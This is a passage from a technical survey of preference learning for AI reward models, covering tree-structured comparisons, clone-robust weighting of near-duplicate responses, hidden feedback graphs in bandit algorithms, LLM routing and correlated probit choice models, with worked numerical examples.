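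In another test, the team used each reward model to pick the best of 4 to 512 responses to each prompt, then fine-tuned Alpaca-7B on the picks. Results kept improving with more candidates when the tree-based reward model did the picking, but hardly changed with the ordinary one. This suggests that the tree-based model was better at telling good responses from slightly better ones, a skill that comparisons of two endings to the same text should teach. Adding comparisons that involved unfinished responses, cut off partway down the tree, made the results worse.

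Trees can also save reading time. Excluding the shared beginning, the average response that a labeller had to read was 21% shorter than in the ordinary dataset. Part of this reduction came from the tree responses being shorter even with the shared beginning included, and there was almost no saving for dialogue summaries.

These results are good evidence that the whole procedure helped 7-billion-parameter models on these tasks, but much weaker evidence for the theory, because the two datasets differed in more than their overlap. The independent responses were sampled at a fixed temperature of 1.2, while sampling for the trees started at 1.4 and became less random with depth. GPT-4 also received the shared beginning separately, which may have improved its labels. Isolating the effect of overlap would require independent responses with the same variety and labels of the same quality.

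The theory also concerns a growing number of comparisons for a single prompt, whereas the experiments spread 20,000 comparisons over many prompts with at most eight responses each. Qiu and colleagues say that the analysis extends easily to many prompts, but they don't work this out. They trained tree-based reward models on about 21,000, 42,000 and 85,000 comparisons, and performance improved with more data. They didn't vary the amount of data for independent responses, which would have tested the prediction that trees lose their advantage when data is plentiful.

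### Shared text and assumed similarity

L1 and L2 start with the same words because they share a branch of the tree. If a labeller prefers L1, the reason must lie in the endings, in how they fit the beginning, or in a labelling error. The reason can't be that one answer recommended water and the other ice. This narrows down which feature decided the preference, a problem that the first section described. Step-level DPO, which *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses alongside its own tree method, also relies on a shared beginning, since it trains on a better and a worse continuation of the same partial text.

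The idea that L1 and L2 deserve similar scores is an assumption. In their proofs, Qiu and colleagues treat leaves in the same subtree as very similar and leaves in different subtrees as entirely dissimilar, though they note that similarity fades gradually as the shared beginning gets shorter. Whatever the length of the shared beginning, two responses can be similar in text but not in quality, or the reverse. For example, two solutions to a maths problem can be identical until the last line, where one makes an arithmetic error, and two answers with different openings can give the same advice.

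Another weakness is that the definition of a similarity edge uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one score helps predict another, but not whether the two move in the same direction. A political claim and its negation could qualify, because a reward model that gives one a high score will probably give the other a low one. The network would then predict similar scores for both.

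Qiu and colleagues also assume that a trained reward model performs almost optimal inference over the network. They argue that training keeps adjusting the model as long as it contradicts a comparison, so the finished model satisfies all the comparisons together as well as it can. This makes it plausible that the model fits the compared pairs, but it doesn't show how the model will score the responses in between. That depends on generalization inside the network, which a later section covers. They suggest that experiments could measure the similarity edges but leave this to future work.

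### Later work on comparison patterns

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, bound the error of a learned reward without using an Induced Bayesian Network. They find that the margin (how far apart the compared responses are in quality) and the connectivity of the comparisons determine how many comparisons are needed. This supports the argument's general claim that the pattern of comparisons matters as well as their number.

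*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) applies the idea to a common shortcut, in which the developer generates N responses and builds preference pairs from the best ones. If each pair consists of the best and worst responses, a larger N widens the margin between them but concentrates the comparisons on a single pair of outcomes. Comparisons among middling responses become rare, which weakens connectivity. Random pairs of leaves, as in the tree experiments, avoid this problem, but a developer who kept only the clearest preferences from each tree could reintroduce it.

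A developer may not need to generate responses as a tree. *LEAF* (2026), a reinforcement-learning method for language models that process speech, samples complete responses independently, then finds groups that begin with exactly the same text and uses them to assign credit to stretches of a response. This requires no extra generation, but there may be no shared beginnings at a given point in the text. LEAF uses numerical rewards, so it doesn't show whether building trees after sampling would improve a reward model trained on preferences.

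*Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (2026) measures the similarity between responses instead of assuming it. Its method, GraphAE, connects responses whose hidden states in the reward model are similar and spreads rewards along those connections. Answers with different openings can therefore inform each other, and a shared opening isn't enough to connect two answers. According to the paper, this may work less well when the hidden states contain little information about preferences.

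## Near-duplicate responses and double counting

A tree produces similar responses by design, but preference datasets also contain unplanned near-copies, because a language model tends to give the same few answers in different words. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that the number of versions of an answer reflects how developers sampled and filtered the responses as much as what people prefer. Standard training treats each version as a separate response, so this number can determine which answer gets the highest score.

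Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, approached the problem through voting theory, which has long studied what happens when someone adds a "clone" of an existing candidate to an election. An earlier section covered the double counting of pairs from one ranking. Near-duplicate responses can distort the scores even when every comparison is a separate, honest judgement.

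### Why a copy changes the scores

Suppose a developer has three descriptions of Paris, about romance, art and food, and three groups of raters:

| Share of raters | Likes best | Second | Least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Romance | Art | Food |
| 30% | Food | Romance | Art |
| 30% | Art | Food | Romance |

Procaccia and colleagues use these groups in a proof. Each rater follows a Bradley-Terry model, preferring their first choice to their second 91% of the time and to their third 99% of the time. Across all raters, romance is then preferred to art 64% of the time, art to food 64%, and food to romance 55%.

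No single set of scores can reproduce these three win rates, so the Bradley-Terry fit can only approximate them. A small increase in a response's score changes the loss in proportion to the sum, over all its opponents, of its predicted win rate minus its actual one. At the best fit this sum is zero, so each response's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate. The fit therefore ranks responses by their average win rate, as the Borda count does in elections.

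Now the developer adds exact copies of the food description. The scores below are an original calculation that assumes unlimited ratings and gives every pair equal weight. Only differences between scores matter, so food's score is fixed at 0.

| Versions of food | Romance | Art | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 10 | −0.09 | 0.46 | 0 |

Adding one copy of food puts art ahead of romance, and with ten versions of food, romance comes last, even though nobody's tastes have changed. This happens because each copy adds a comparison that art usually wins and romance usually loses.

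Copying descriptions of food therefore helps art more than it helps food. Anyone who wanted a reward model to favour art could fill the dataset with descriptions of food. The published abstract by Procaccia and colleagues lists both adversarial manipulation and accidental repetition as causes of unbalanced data.

If all raters shared the same Bradley-Terry scores, copies would do no harm given enough data. The true scores would match the win rate of every pair, so the weight on each pair wouldn't matter. When raters disagree, a single set of scores may not match every win rate, and copies change which pairs it fits most closely. Extra options can also change how people choose between two existing ones, which is a separate problem covered in a later section.

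### Weighting responses by the space around them

Procaccia and colleagues call a method "robust to approximate clones" if a new response that is close enough to an existing one has almost no effect. For any tolerance δ, there must be a distance ε such that adding a response within ε of an existing one has two results:

- The two similar responses get scores within δ of each other.
- No existing response's score changes by more than δ.

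The standard fit fails this test even at distance zero, as the Paris example shows. Developers can merge exact copies before training, but the paraphrases would remain separate.

The proposed repair gives each response y a weight w(y). Every possible response is a point in a space S, and w(y) is the share of S that lies closer to y than to any other response in the dataset. A response in a crowded region gets a small weight. The loss is

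loss = −sum over pairs of w(x) × w(y) × P(x beats y) × log σ(r(x) − r(y)) + (λ/2) × sum of w(x) × r(x)²,

where the first sum takes each pair in both orders. P is the win rate in the data, and the last term stops the scores from growing without limit.

For example, let S be a square with sides of length 1 and put responses at three of its corners. Procaccia and colleagues calculate the weights before and after adding a near-copy of the response at (1, 1):

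| Response | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1), the near-copy | – | 0.395 |

The two similar responses together have a weight of 0.42, not much more than the 0.375 that one of them had alone. In the Paris example, if each topic starts with a weight of 1/3 and the two food responses share the weight for their topic, the fit gives the same scores as before the copy was added.

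The weighted fit ranks responses by a weighted average win rate. It approximates the result the standard fit would give if the dataset contained every response in S, with each missing response assigned the comparisons of its nearest neighbour.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted fit is robust to approximate clones. Adding a response at distance ε from an existing one changes no score by more than a constant times √ε, so the bound halves when the copy is four times closer. The proof assumes that raters' scores change gradually with distance and that each pair's observed win rate equals its true win rate. The constant grows as the smallest weight in the dataset shrinks, so the guarantee is weaker for datasets that already contain many similar responses.

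### The Paris experiment

Procaccia and colleagues also tested the method on text. They had GPT-4o mini, a small 2024 language model, write short descriptions of Paris about romance, art or food. They then had the same model play the raters, instructing it to take on one of three sets of interests. These matched the three groups above in their proportions and order of preference.

The first dataset had 1,000 comparisons between descriptions on randomly drawn topics. The second also had 1,000 but added "restaurants" as a fourth topic, which raised the share of descriptions about eating from a third to a half. The team turned each description into a list of 1,500 numbers, trained a small neural network to score it, and averaged the results over 20 training runs.

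The standard fit gave romance the highest average score on the first dataset and art the highest on the second. Weighting the fit hardly changed the averages, and romance still ranked first. To estimate the weights, the team drew 100,000 random points from a 1,500-dimensional cube and counted how often each description was the nearest. Romance also ranked first when they drew the points from a region closer to the real descriptions.

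The experiment shows that the failure can happen with ordinary text and a neural reward model, but not how often. It used the groups of raters from the proof, which were designed to make the ranking flip. Procaccia and colleagues say that real answers to "Describe Paris" may not divide so sharply by topic, and they leave the frequency of near-copies in real datasets to future research.

The samples were also small relative to the expected differences. If the simulated raters always followed their stated interests, romance's average win rate should be 3.3 percentage points above art's in the first dataset, and art's should be 5 points above romance's in the second. With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error of each lead is between 2.5 and 3 points. Procaccia and colleagues argue that the change is too large to come from random variation alone, but averaging over training runs doesn't remove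 the chance variation in the comparisons.

It is also unclear how well the weights measured similarity. A random point in that cube is typically at least 11 units from any given description, while no two descriptions can be more than 2 units apart. All the descriptions are so close to equally far from the point that small differences unrelated to topic could determine which one is nearest.

### Choosing the distance

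The weights depend on the developer's choice of distance, and this choice can decide the winner even if the dataset contains no copies. If the original three descriptions of Paris are equally far apart, each has a weight of 1/3 and romance wins. If romance and art are close together because both describe culture, they might each have a weight of 1/4, and food 1/2. Art then wins, with a weighted average win rate of 53.5% against 51.0% for romance. Adding a copy of food to the standard fit gives the same result.

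Halpern and colleagues, who include all three people who wrote the original paper, accept in their survey that the guarantee holds only relative to a chosen embedding, distance and space S. The developer no longer has to find duplicates but must specify when two responses count as close.

As with tree-structured data, two responses can have similar text but differ in quality. If raters judge two near-copies very differently, the assumption behind the proof fails. The harm is smaller than with the kernels in the section on dueling bandits, because these weights don't copy scores from one response to another. The worse response can still get a low score, but comparisons involving either response get less weight.

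Some voting methods handle exact copies without measuring the distance between responses. Halpern and colleagues discuss one called "maximal lotteries". A maximal lottery picks a response at random, using probabilities that no other lottery can beat on average. In the Paris example, it picks romance 42% of the time, art 15% and food 42%, and adding an exact copy of food leaves food's total share unchanged. Near-copies can still change the lottery, however similar they are. If raters prefer a new version of food to the old one 50.1% of the time and otherwise treat them alike, the new version takes the whole 42%. This change is harmless to users, but it violates the requirement that similar responses get similar treatment.

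### The cost in evidence

Reducing a response's weight makes the comparisons that involve it count for less. This matters when ratings are scarce, because another rater's judgement of a near-copy is real evidence about the answer both versions give.

Averaging the two versions' ratings reduces noise less when their weights are unequal. In the square example, one version has almost 16 times the weight of the other. With equally many ratings of each, the variance of their weighted average is 89% of the variance from one version alone, whereas equal weights would reduce it to 50%.

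The problem is worse when one answer dominates the dataset. Suppose 91 of 100 responses are near-copies of one answer, the other nine are all different, and each of the ten answers covers a tenth of S. If a developer collects 10,000 comparisons of random pairs, only about 73 are between two of the nine unusual responses. The weighted fit gives those 73 comparisons 79% of the total weight, so its scores depend mainly on a few noisy judgements. If the developer can identify the near-copies, removing them before paying raters would avoid wasting comparisons on them.

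The theory assumes plenty of ratings for every pair, but in practice a generated response often appears in only one comparison. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses and treating each group as a single option. This gives more ratings per option, but the developer has to choose the groups.

Later work offers more even weights. Berriaud (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, independently studied the same problem for other collections, such as the tasks in a benchmark or the questions in an app that matches voters with parties. Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, extended the approach to any measure of distance. Their simplest version works as follows:

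1. Choose a radius and link every two items that are no further apart than this.
2. Put items in the same group if they are linked to each other and to exactly the same other items.
3. Give every group the same total weight and divide it equally among the group's members.
4. Average the weights over all radii from zero to a chosen maximum.

With a maximum radius of 0.5, the two similar responses in the square would each get a weight of 0.18, and the other two would each get 0.32.

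Berriaud and colleagues also limit the effect of adding many copies at once, whereas the theorem for the weighted fit covers adding one at a time. Suppose a feed contains ten unrelated posts and someone adds 90 slight variations of one of them. With equal weights, the 91 versions would make up 91% of what users see. If the versions differ from each other by at most a thousandth of the maximum radius, the new weights reduce their share to about 10%. The paper mentions RLHF as a possible use, but its guarantees cover the weights, not the scores of a reward model trained with them.

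### When the number of copies is informative

Sometimes the number of similar responses is useful information. If the responses in a dataset are a fair sample of what the language model writes, a response's average win rate is its chance of beating what a user would otherwise have received. If half of the model's answers are about food, an answer about art may be the better replacement. The weighted fit instead compares each response with a random point in S, and S may consist mostly of text that no model would write.

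The source of the copies matters too. Ten people independently writing the same objection is evidence that it is widely shared, but one person posting it ten times is not. Weights that depend only on the text treat both cases alike. Berriaud and colleagues designed their weights for coordinated campaigns, in which many accounts post variations of one claim to make it look popular. They argue that the choice of distance measure should be transparent and agreed upon, since it affects who gets seen.

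Robustness makes the scores stable, but they can still be wrong for a divided population. Procaccia and colleagues prove that no method can recover the raters' average score for each response from comparisons, even with unlimited data. For example, if all raters score response B 0.69 points above response A, A wins a third of the time. A also wins a third of the time if half of the raters score B 4.61 points above A and the other half score it 0.65 points below, but B's average lead is then 1.98 points. No weighting of the comparisons can distinguish these two populations.

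## Learning which ratings reveal which: hidden feedback graphs

The feedback-graph algorithms in an earlier section divide each observed loss by the probability of seeing it. To calculate this probability for an option, the learner has to know every choice that would have revealed that option's loss.

Often the learner can't know which choices would have revealed the results of others. *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs Without the Graphs* gives the example of an online shop that chooses a price for each visitor. A visitor who buys at $30 would also have bought at any lower price. But the shop doesn't know whether the visitor would have paid $50, so it can't tell whether a price of $50 would have revealed the result for $30.

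How much side observations help depends on what the learner can find out about the graph. In some problems, it observes the whole graph only after choosing. In others, it observes only the losses that its choices reveal. Sometimes it can predict the graph from the context, such as a user's prompt.

### When the graph appears after the choice

A website may have to assign news feeds to users before it knows what the feeds will contain. If two feeds turn out to carry the same story, a user's click on that story in one feed shows that they would have clicked on it in the other. Kocák, Neu and colleagues (2026; first published in 2014) use this example in *Efficient learning by implicit exploration in bandit problems with side observations* to illustrate a feedback graph that the learner sees only after choosing.

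The delay matters most when arrows run one way, because one-way arrows can make the loss estimates vary wildly. The earlier remedy was to occasionally pick from a set of options that together reveal all the others. That doesn't work here because the learner can't find that set before seeing the graph.

Kocák and colleagues leave the choice alone and change the estimate instead:

estimated loss = observed loss / (q + γ),

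where q is the probability of seeing the loss and γ is a small positive number. Take a loss of 0.6 and γ = 0.05. If q is 0.25, the estimate is 2.0 when the learner sees the loss, instead of 2.4, and it averages 0.5 instead of 0.6. If q is only 0.001, the estimate is 11.8 instead of 600, and it averages 0.012.

An option the learner rarely sees therefore looks nearly perfect. Its share of the weight grows until the learner picks it, or picks something that reveals it. The researchers call the method "implicit exploration" because the learner explores in this way without ever setting aside rounds for it.

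The proof still works despite this bias. On average, the estimates never overstate an option's loss, so the bias can't steer the learner away from the best option. They understate the learner's own loss by at most γQ per round, where Q is now the sum of p(i)/(q(i) + γ) over all options. In the baker's problem with 100 batch sizes, when the learner's probabilities halved from each size to the next, Q was about 50 without γ. It falls to about 3.6 with γ = 0.01.

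The resulting algorithm, Exp3-IX, has a regret of √(αT) up to logarithmic factors, where T is the number of rounds and α is the average independence number of the graphs, which can be much smaller than the largest. The algorithm doesn't need T in advance, but after each choice it still needs information about which options would have revealed each observed loss.

### When an opponent sets the losses and hides the graph

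Side observations can be worthless if the learner never sees the graphs. Cohen and colleagues prove that an opponent who chooses both the losses and the hidden graphs can force any learner's regret to at least a constant times √(KT), the rate for an ordinary bandit problem with K options. This holds even when choosing nearly any option reveals the losses of nearly all the others.

The construction hides some of the best option's good results. Every loss is 0 or 1. With 100 options and 10,000 rounds, ordinary options have a loss of 1 half the time, and the best option has a loss of 1 only 48.75% of the time. Whichever option the learner picks, it sees any given other option's loss in 97.5% of rounds. The missing 2.5% is random for ordinary options, but the best option's loss is hidden only when it is 0.

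| Result for an option the learner did not pick | Best option | Any ordinary option |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of 0, seen | 48.75% | 48.75% |
| Loss of 1, seen | 48.75% | 48.75% |
| Loss of 0, not seen | 2.5% | 1.25% |
| Loss of 1, not seen | 0% | 1.25% |

The learner can't tell the last two rows apart, so all the options look the same to it. It can only identify the best option by picking it many times, just as it would without side observations.

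Seeing the graph after each round would solve the problem. When the best option has a loss of 1, every option reveals it, so the learner divides the loss by 1. When an ordinary option has a loss of 1, only about 97.5% of the options reveal it, so the learner divides the loss by about 0.975. The estimates then average 0.4875 for the best option and 0.5 for an ordinary one, the correct values.

The result is a worst case, but the mechanism behind it only requires the chance of seeing a rating to depend on what the rating is. This could easily happen with volunteered feedback, for example if users are more likely to rate an answer they dislike.

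If the learner doesn't always see the loss of its own choice, hiding the graph can make learning impossible. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two options. One always has a loss of 0.5. The other has a loss of 1 either three eighths or five eighths of the time, and a loss of 0 otherwise, but the learner doesn't know which rate is correct. Whatever it picks, it sees a 0 in three eighths of rounds, a 1 in three eighths and nothing in the remaining quarter. The missing losses are all 0s in the first case and all 1s in the second, so no amount of data can distinguish the two cases, and the regret is at least T/16 in the worst case. Every graph in this example is strongly observable, and Alon and colleagues showed that a regret of about √(αT) is possible for such graphs when the learner sees them.

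### When the losses come from fixed distributions

Most of the benefit returns if each option's losses come from a fixed distribution and the graphs don't depend on the losses. The graphs can still change every round, and the learner never sees them. Each loss the learner sees is then a fair sample of that option's losses, so the learner can average the losses it sees without dividing by q.

Cohen and colleagues' algorithm gradually discards bad options:

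1. List all the options still in the running.
2. Pick one at random from the list, and cross off every option whose loss the pick reveals. Repeat until the list is empty, which gives one new loss for every option.
3. Repeat the first two steps until the average losses are accurate to within ε, which starts at 1/4.
4. Discard every option whose average exceeds the lowest by more than 2ε, halve ε and start again.

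The savings come from the second step, where each pick crosses off, on average, at least 1/(2α) of the options left on the list. Emptying the list provably takes at most 10α ln K picks on average. For K = 10,000 options and an independence number α of 5, that is at most about 460 picks.

In the earlier example of 100 responses in five groups, each pick reveals a loss for every response in its group, so five picks, one per group, cover all 100. Over a million rounds, the algorithm needs 612 losses per response in its first phase. It gets them in about 3,060 picks without knowing that the groups exist, compared with 61,200 picks if each revealed only its own loss. The regret is again about √(αT), up to logarithmic factors, as it is for a learner that sees the graphs.

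The side observations may help less towards the end. The few good options that remain by then may not reveal one another, in which case the learner has to test each one separately.

The condition that the graphs don't depend on the losses is easy to break, and the online shop breaks it. Suppose a third of visitors would pay at most $20, a third $40 and a third $60, and the shop offers $30 or $50 at random. Two thirds of visitors would buy at $30. But an offer of $50 reveals the result for $30 only when the visitor buys, so 75% of the results the shop sees for $30 are sales, rather than two thirds. The shop could avoid this error by counting only visitors to whom it offered $30, but then it would gain nothing from its side observations.

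### When side observations arrive at random

In *Online learning with Erdős-Rényi side-observation graphs*, Kocák, Neu and Valko (2026; first published in 2016) let an opponent set the losses but not the graph. Each option that the learner doesn't pick reveals its loss with probability r, independently of everything else. The learner doesn't know r.

The probability of seeing option i's loss is then

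q(i) = p(i) + (1 − p(i)) × r,

where p(i) is the probability of picking it. If r is the same in every round, the learner can estimate it from the share of side observations that have arrived so far. If r changes from round to round, past rounds are no guide, and a single round gives too little data for a reliable estimate.

Their algorithm, Exp3-Res, gets around this by never estimating r. It relies on the fact that an event with probability q takes 1/q attempts on average to happen for the first time. To estimate the loss of an option i that it has seen, the learner does the following:

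1. Put all the options in random order, leaving out i and the option it picked.
2. Go through them one at a time. For each, flip a coin that lands heads with probability p(i). Count a success if the coin lands heads or if that option revealed its loss in this round.
3. Stop at the first success, and multiply i's loss by the number of options checked. If there is no success, multiply it by K − 1.

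Each check succeeds with probability q(i), so the multiplier averages almost exactly 1/q(i). For example, if there are 50 options, p(i) = 0.02 and r = 0.2, then q(i) is 0.216 and the multiplier averages about 4.6.

When r is constant, the regret grows as √(T/r), up to logarithmic factors. For 100 options and r = 0.1, that is about three times lower than without side observations. The proof requires r to be at least ln T / (2K − 2) in every round. With 50 options and 500 rounds, r must be at least 6.3%, or about three side observations per round.

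Kocák and colleagues simulated a problem of that size with randomly drifting losses. When r was above the minimum, Exp3-Res did about as well as a version given the exact value of r. When r was close to zero, it did slightly worse than an algorithm that doesn't use side observations. The simulated feedback followed the assumptions of the theory, so these results don't show what happens if some options reveal their losses more often than others.

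*Learning on the Edge* (2022) models that case by giving each arrow its own unknown probability. Its algorithm first tries the options in turn to estimate these probabilities, then commits to an estimated graph and runs a standard algorithm on it. *Online Learning with Uncertain Feedback Graphs* (2021) starts from a given graph that may contain errors. Under mild conditions, the average regret per round still falls towards zero.

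### Predicting the graph from the context

When each decision comes with a context, the learner may be able to predict the graph before choosing. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Contextual Bandits with Uninformed Feedback Graphs*, do this with an extension of SquareCB.G, the algorithm from an earlier section that needed to see the graph first. The new version, SquareCB.UG, uses two regression programs. In each round, it takes five steps:

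1. Observe the context.
2. Use the first program to predict the loss f(j) of every option j, and the second to predict the probability g(i, j) that picking i will reveal the loss of j.
3. Choose the probabilities p that minimise the worst case, over all possible true losses, of

   expected regret in this round − (γ/4) × sum over i and j of p(i) × g(i, j) × (f(j) − true loss of j)².

4. Pick an option using these probabilities.
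5. Train the first program on the losses that the pick revealed, and the second on which losses it did and didn't reveal.

Step 3 is the rule from SquareCB.G, with the predicted graph in place of the true one.

The substitution is risky if the learner expects much more information than it gets. Suppose the true probability of an arrow is 1% and the program predicts 10%. The squared error is 0.0081, the same as for predicting 59% when the true probability is 50%. But the learner expects ten times as much information as it will receive in the first case, and only 1.18 times as much in the second.

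Zhang and colleagues therefore train the graph program with log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the program gave to the observed outcome. Log loss controls the squared error divided by the sum of the true and predicted probabilities. That ratio is 0.074 in the first case and 0.007 in the second, so the harmful mistake is penalized about ten times as much.

The regret is about √(αT × R), up to logarithmic factors, where R is the excess prediction error of whichever program does worse. If the learner sees only the arrows from its own picks, α is the largest independence number among the graphs the second program could predict. A program flexible enough to predict very sparse graphs therefore weakens the guarantee, even if the real graphs are dense. If the learner sees the whole graph after each round, α depends only on the independence numbers of the real graphs.

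The theorem assumes that the true average losses and the true arrow probabilities both follow functions the programs can represent. It also assumes that the programs predict almost as well as the best such functions, and that the graphs are strongly observable. The proof also needs the losses the learner sees in any context to have the same average as the losses it doesn't see, which these assumptions don't guarantee. Without this condition, Cohen and colleagues' example with hidden good results would contradict the theorem, because its losses and arrows have fixed average rates that a program could represent.

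### Tests on auctions

Zhang and colleagues tested SquareCB.UG on first-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. A bidder who wins learns what the item is worth to them and can work out what any higher bid would have earned. A bidder who loses learns the winning bid, so they know any bid below it would also have lost. The feedback graph's independence number is at most 2, however many bids are possible.

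The experiments used two artificial datasets of 5,000 auctions, with 26, 51 or 76 possible bids, and 5,000 real eBay auctions, with 51, 101 or 151 possible bids. SquareCB.UG had the lowest regret on all three datasets. On the artificial data, adding possible bids hardly raised its regret but did raise that of SquareCB, which ignores side observations. A greedy learner that always chose the bid with the best predicted result did well when the contexts were varied, but about as badly as never bidding when they weren't.

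These tests don't show that the method can learn an arbitrary graph. With 151 bids there are 22,801 possible arrows, but the highest competing bid determines all of them, so the program only had to predict that one number. The competing bid also affects the losses, so the auctions don't strictly meet the extra condition above. The algorithm worked anyway, which is encouraging, although the results on artificial data average only four runs per setting.

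### Choosing among language models

A company with access to several language models can save money by routing each query to the cheapest one that will answer it well. The router normally receives feedback only on the chosen model's answer. But many models have similar training data and designs, so one model's success may be evidence of how well the others would have answered.

*Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (Sridhar, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) uses two small neural networks to fill in the missing information. One predicts how strongly the language models' performance on a query is correlated, and the router turns these correlations into a feedback graph before choosing a model. The other predicts a "surrogate reward" for each model that the graph links to the chosen one. The actual reward is accuracy minus a penalty for cost.

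The first algorithm, CABS-C, subtracts its estimate of each model's average prediction error from the surrogate rewards, then trains on the corrected and real rewards together. With m surrogate rewards per round, the main term of the regret bound is the same as it would be with K/(m + 1) models instead of K. For example, with four surrogate rewards per round, the main term for ten models is the same as it would be for two. A second term grows with the noise in the surrogate rewards.

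This gain depends on treating predictions as observations. The router still receives only one real reward per round, and if the predictions are wrong, it assigns high confidence to wrong values, as with response B in the first section. The theory allows for a fixed error in each model's predicted rewards, but Sridhar and colleagues found that the errors also varied with the query.

The second algorithm, CABS-D, guards against CABS-C's mistakes by running it alongside an ordinary learner that uses only real rewards, and gradually shifting weight to whichever seems to be doing better. According to the theorem, its regret is close to that of the better learner. But CABS-D evaluates CABS-C partly by surrogate rewards, so predictions that overrate a model could distort both CABS-C's choices and the comparison between the two learners.

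The table gives the average reward on three routing benchmarks when the cost penalty is low. All the methods shown use linear models. LinUCB and LinTS are standard algorithms that learn only from the chosen model's reward.

| Method | Open LLM Leaderboard v2 | RouterBench | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB | 0.488 | 0.628 | 0.758 |
| LinTS | 0.502 | 0.651 | 0.763 |
| CABS-D | 0.533 | 0.675 | 0.772 |
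| LinUCB with every model's real reward | 0.563 | 0.684 | 0.796 |

CABS-D closes between 26% and 74% of the gap between LinTS and a router that sees every model's real reward. Across all cost levels, Sridhar and colleagues report average gains of 7.0%, 2.3% and 0.8% over the best competing online method on the three benchmarks. CABS-C did worse than LinUCB in five of the six settings where the main results allow a comparison, so keeping real and predicted rewards separate seems to matter.

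It is less clear that the correlations between models produced the gains, because the network that predicts surrogate rewards learned from earlier performance data that LinUCB and LinTS did not have. A fairer test would give those algorithms the same data to start with. The printed rule for drawing the graph is also puzzling. It links two models with probability σ((1 − R)/2), where R is their predicted correlation. If σ is the usual logistic function, two perfectly correlated models have a 50% chance of a link and two unrelated ones have a 62% chance. This may be a misprint, but a router that followed the rule would learn slightly more often about models unlike the one it chose than about similar ones.

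## Estimating which responses are liked together: why pairs are not enough

The same people can like two responses that have nothing else in common. To use such connections between responses, a developer must first find out which responses are liked together.

Developers usually pool pairwise comparisons without regard to who made them. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning Correlated Reward Models* that no number of pooled comparisons can reveal which responses are liked together. Developers can learn this by asking people to choose the best of three options instead.

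### Red buses and blue buses

The usual models of preference assume independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which means that the odds between two options don't depend on which other options are available. For example, in the Plackett-Luce model from the section on rankings, the odds of i against j are e^(r(i) − r(j)), whatever the other options are. When people make a single choice instead of a ranking, economists call this model the logit.

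The economist Gérard Debreu published the standard counterexample in 1960. Suppose half of all commuters prefer red buses and half prefer blue ones. There are two red buses and one blue bus, and commuters who prefer red don't care which red bus they take. Commuters then split 50-50 between any two of the buses, so the logit gives all three the same score and predicts that each gets a third of the commuters. But people who prefer blue still take the blue bus, so the true shares are a half for blue and a quarter for each red bus.

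*RLHF and IIA* (2023) restates the problem for text, using the messages "dog", "cat" and "feline". Adding "feline" shouldn't make anyone less likely to choose "dog", yet the preference models used in RLHF imply that it does. If half of people prefer "dog" and the other half are happy with any word for a cat, the logit model predicts that "dog" gets a third of the choices when there are two cat words and an eleventh when there are ten.

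Here the fitted scores reproduce every pairwise win rate exactly, but the prediction for three options is still wrong. This differs from the problem with near-copies in an earlier section, where the copies changed the fitted scores of existing responses.

One fix is the nested logit, which splits the choice into stages. Commuters first choose a colour and then, if they chose red, a company. This works if the developer knows which options belong together. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues cite a proof that the number of statistical tests needed to recover these groups from data grows at least as fast as the square of the number of options.

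### The correlated probit model

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues instead use the correlated probit model. Each person has a score for every option, and the scores are jointly normal across the population, with means μ and covariance matrix Σ. A person offered a set of options picks the one with their highest score. If the scores for the two red buses are perfectly correlated, they rise and fall together from one person to the next.

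The covariance in the first section described a developer's uncertainty about scores, while here it describes how people differ. The two are the same for someone who has not answered anything yet, because the developer knows only which population the person comes from. A developer who has estimated Σ can therefore use the first section's formulas to update the predictions for that person.

Suppose A and B correlate at 0.8, C is unrelated to both, and all three have mean 0 and variance 1. Before answering any questions, a new person has a 50% chance of preferring B to C. If the person picks A over C, the chance rises to 86%. It would rise to 67% even if A and B were uncorrelated, because the choice suggests that this person doesn't care much for C. The remaining 19 percentage points come from the correlation.

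### What a third option adds

In this example, every pair splits 50-50 across the population. This would be true for any correlation between A and B, because the difference between two normal scores with equal means is positive half the time. The splits would be the same even if people who liked A always hated B.

A choice among all three looks different. C wins if C − A and C − B are both positive. Each difference has variance 2, and their covariance is 1 + r, where r is the correlation between A and B. The correlation between the two differences is therefore (1 + r)/2. Two normal variables with mean 0 and correlation ρ are both positive with probability 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π), so

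P(C wins) = 1/4 + arcsin((1 + r)/2) / (2π).

| Correlation between A and B | Every pair | A wins | B wins | C wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 50-50 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 50-50 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 50-50 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 50-50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The last row is the bus problem, with C as the blue bus. When A and B appeal to the same people, they split those people's votes, and C keeps the rest. If a hundred people each chose once, the estimate of C's share would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points, just enough to tell a correlation of 0.8 from none.

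### What pairs leave open

If the means differ, the probability that option i beats option j is

Φ((μ(i) − μ(j)) / spread of the difference),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and the spread is the standard deviation of the score difference across people. A win rate of 76% fits a mean difference of 1 with a spread of 1.41, or a mean difference of 0.5 with a spread of 0.71. The first describes people who disagree a lot about two options that differ a lot on average, and the second describes milder versions of both.

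Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that for three or more options, whatever the true means and covariances are, infinitely many other combinations give exactly the same win rate for every pair.

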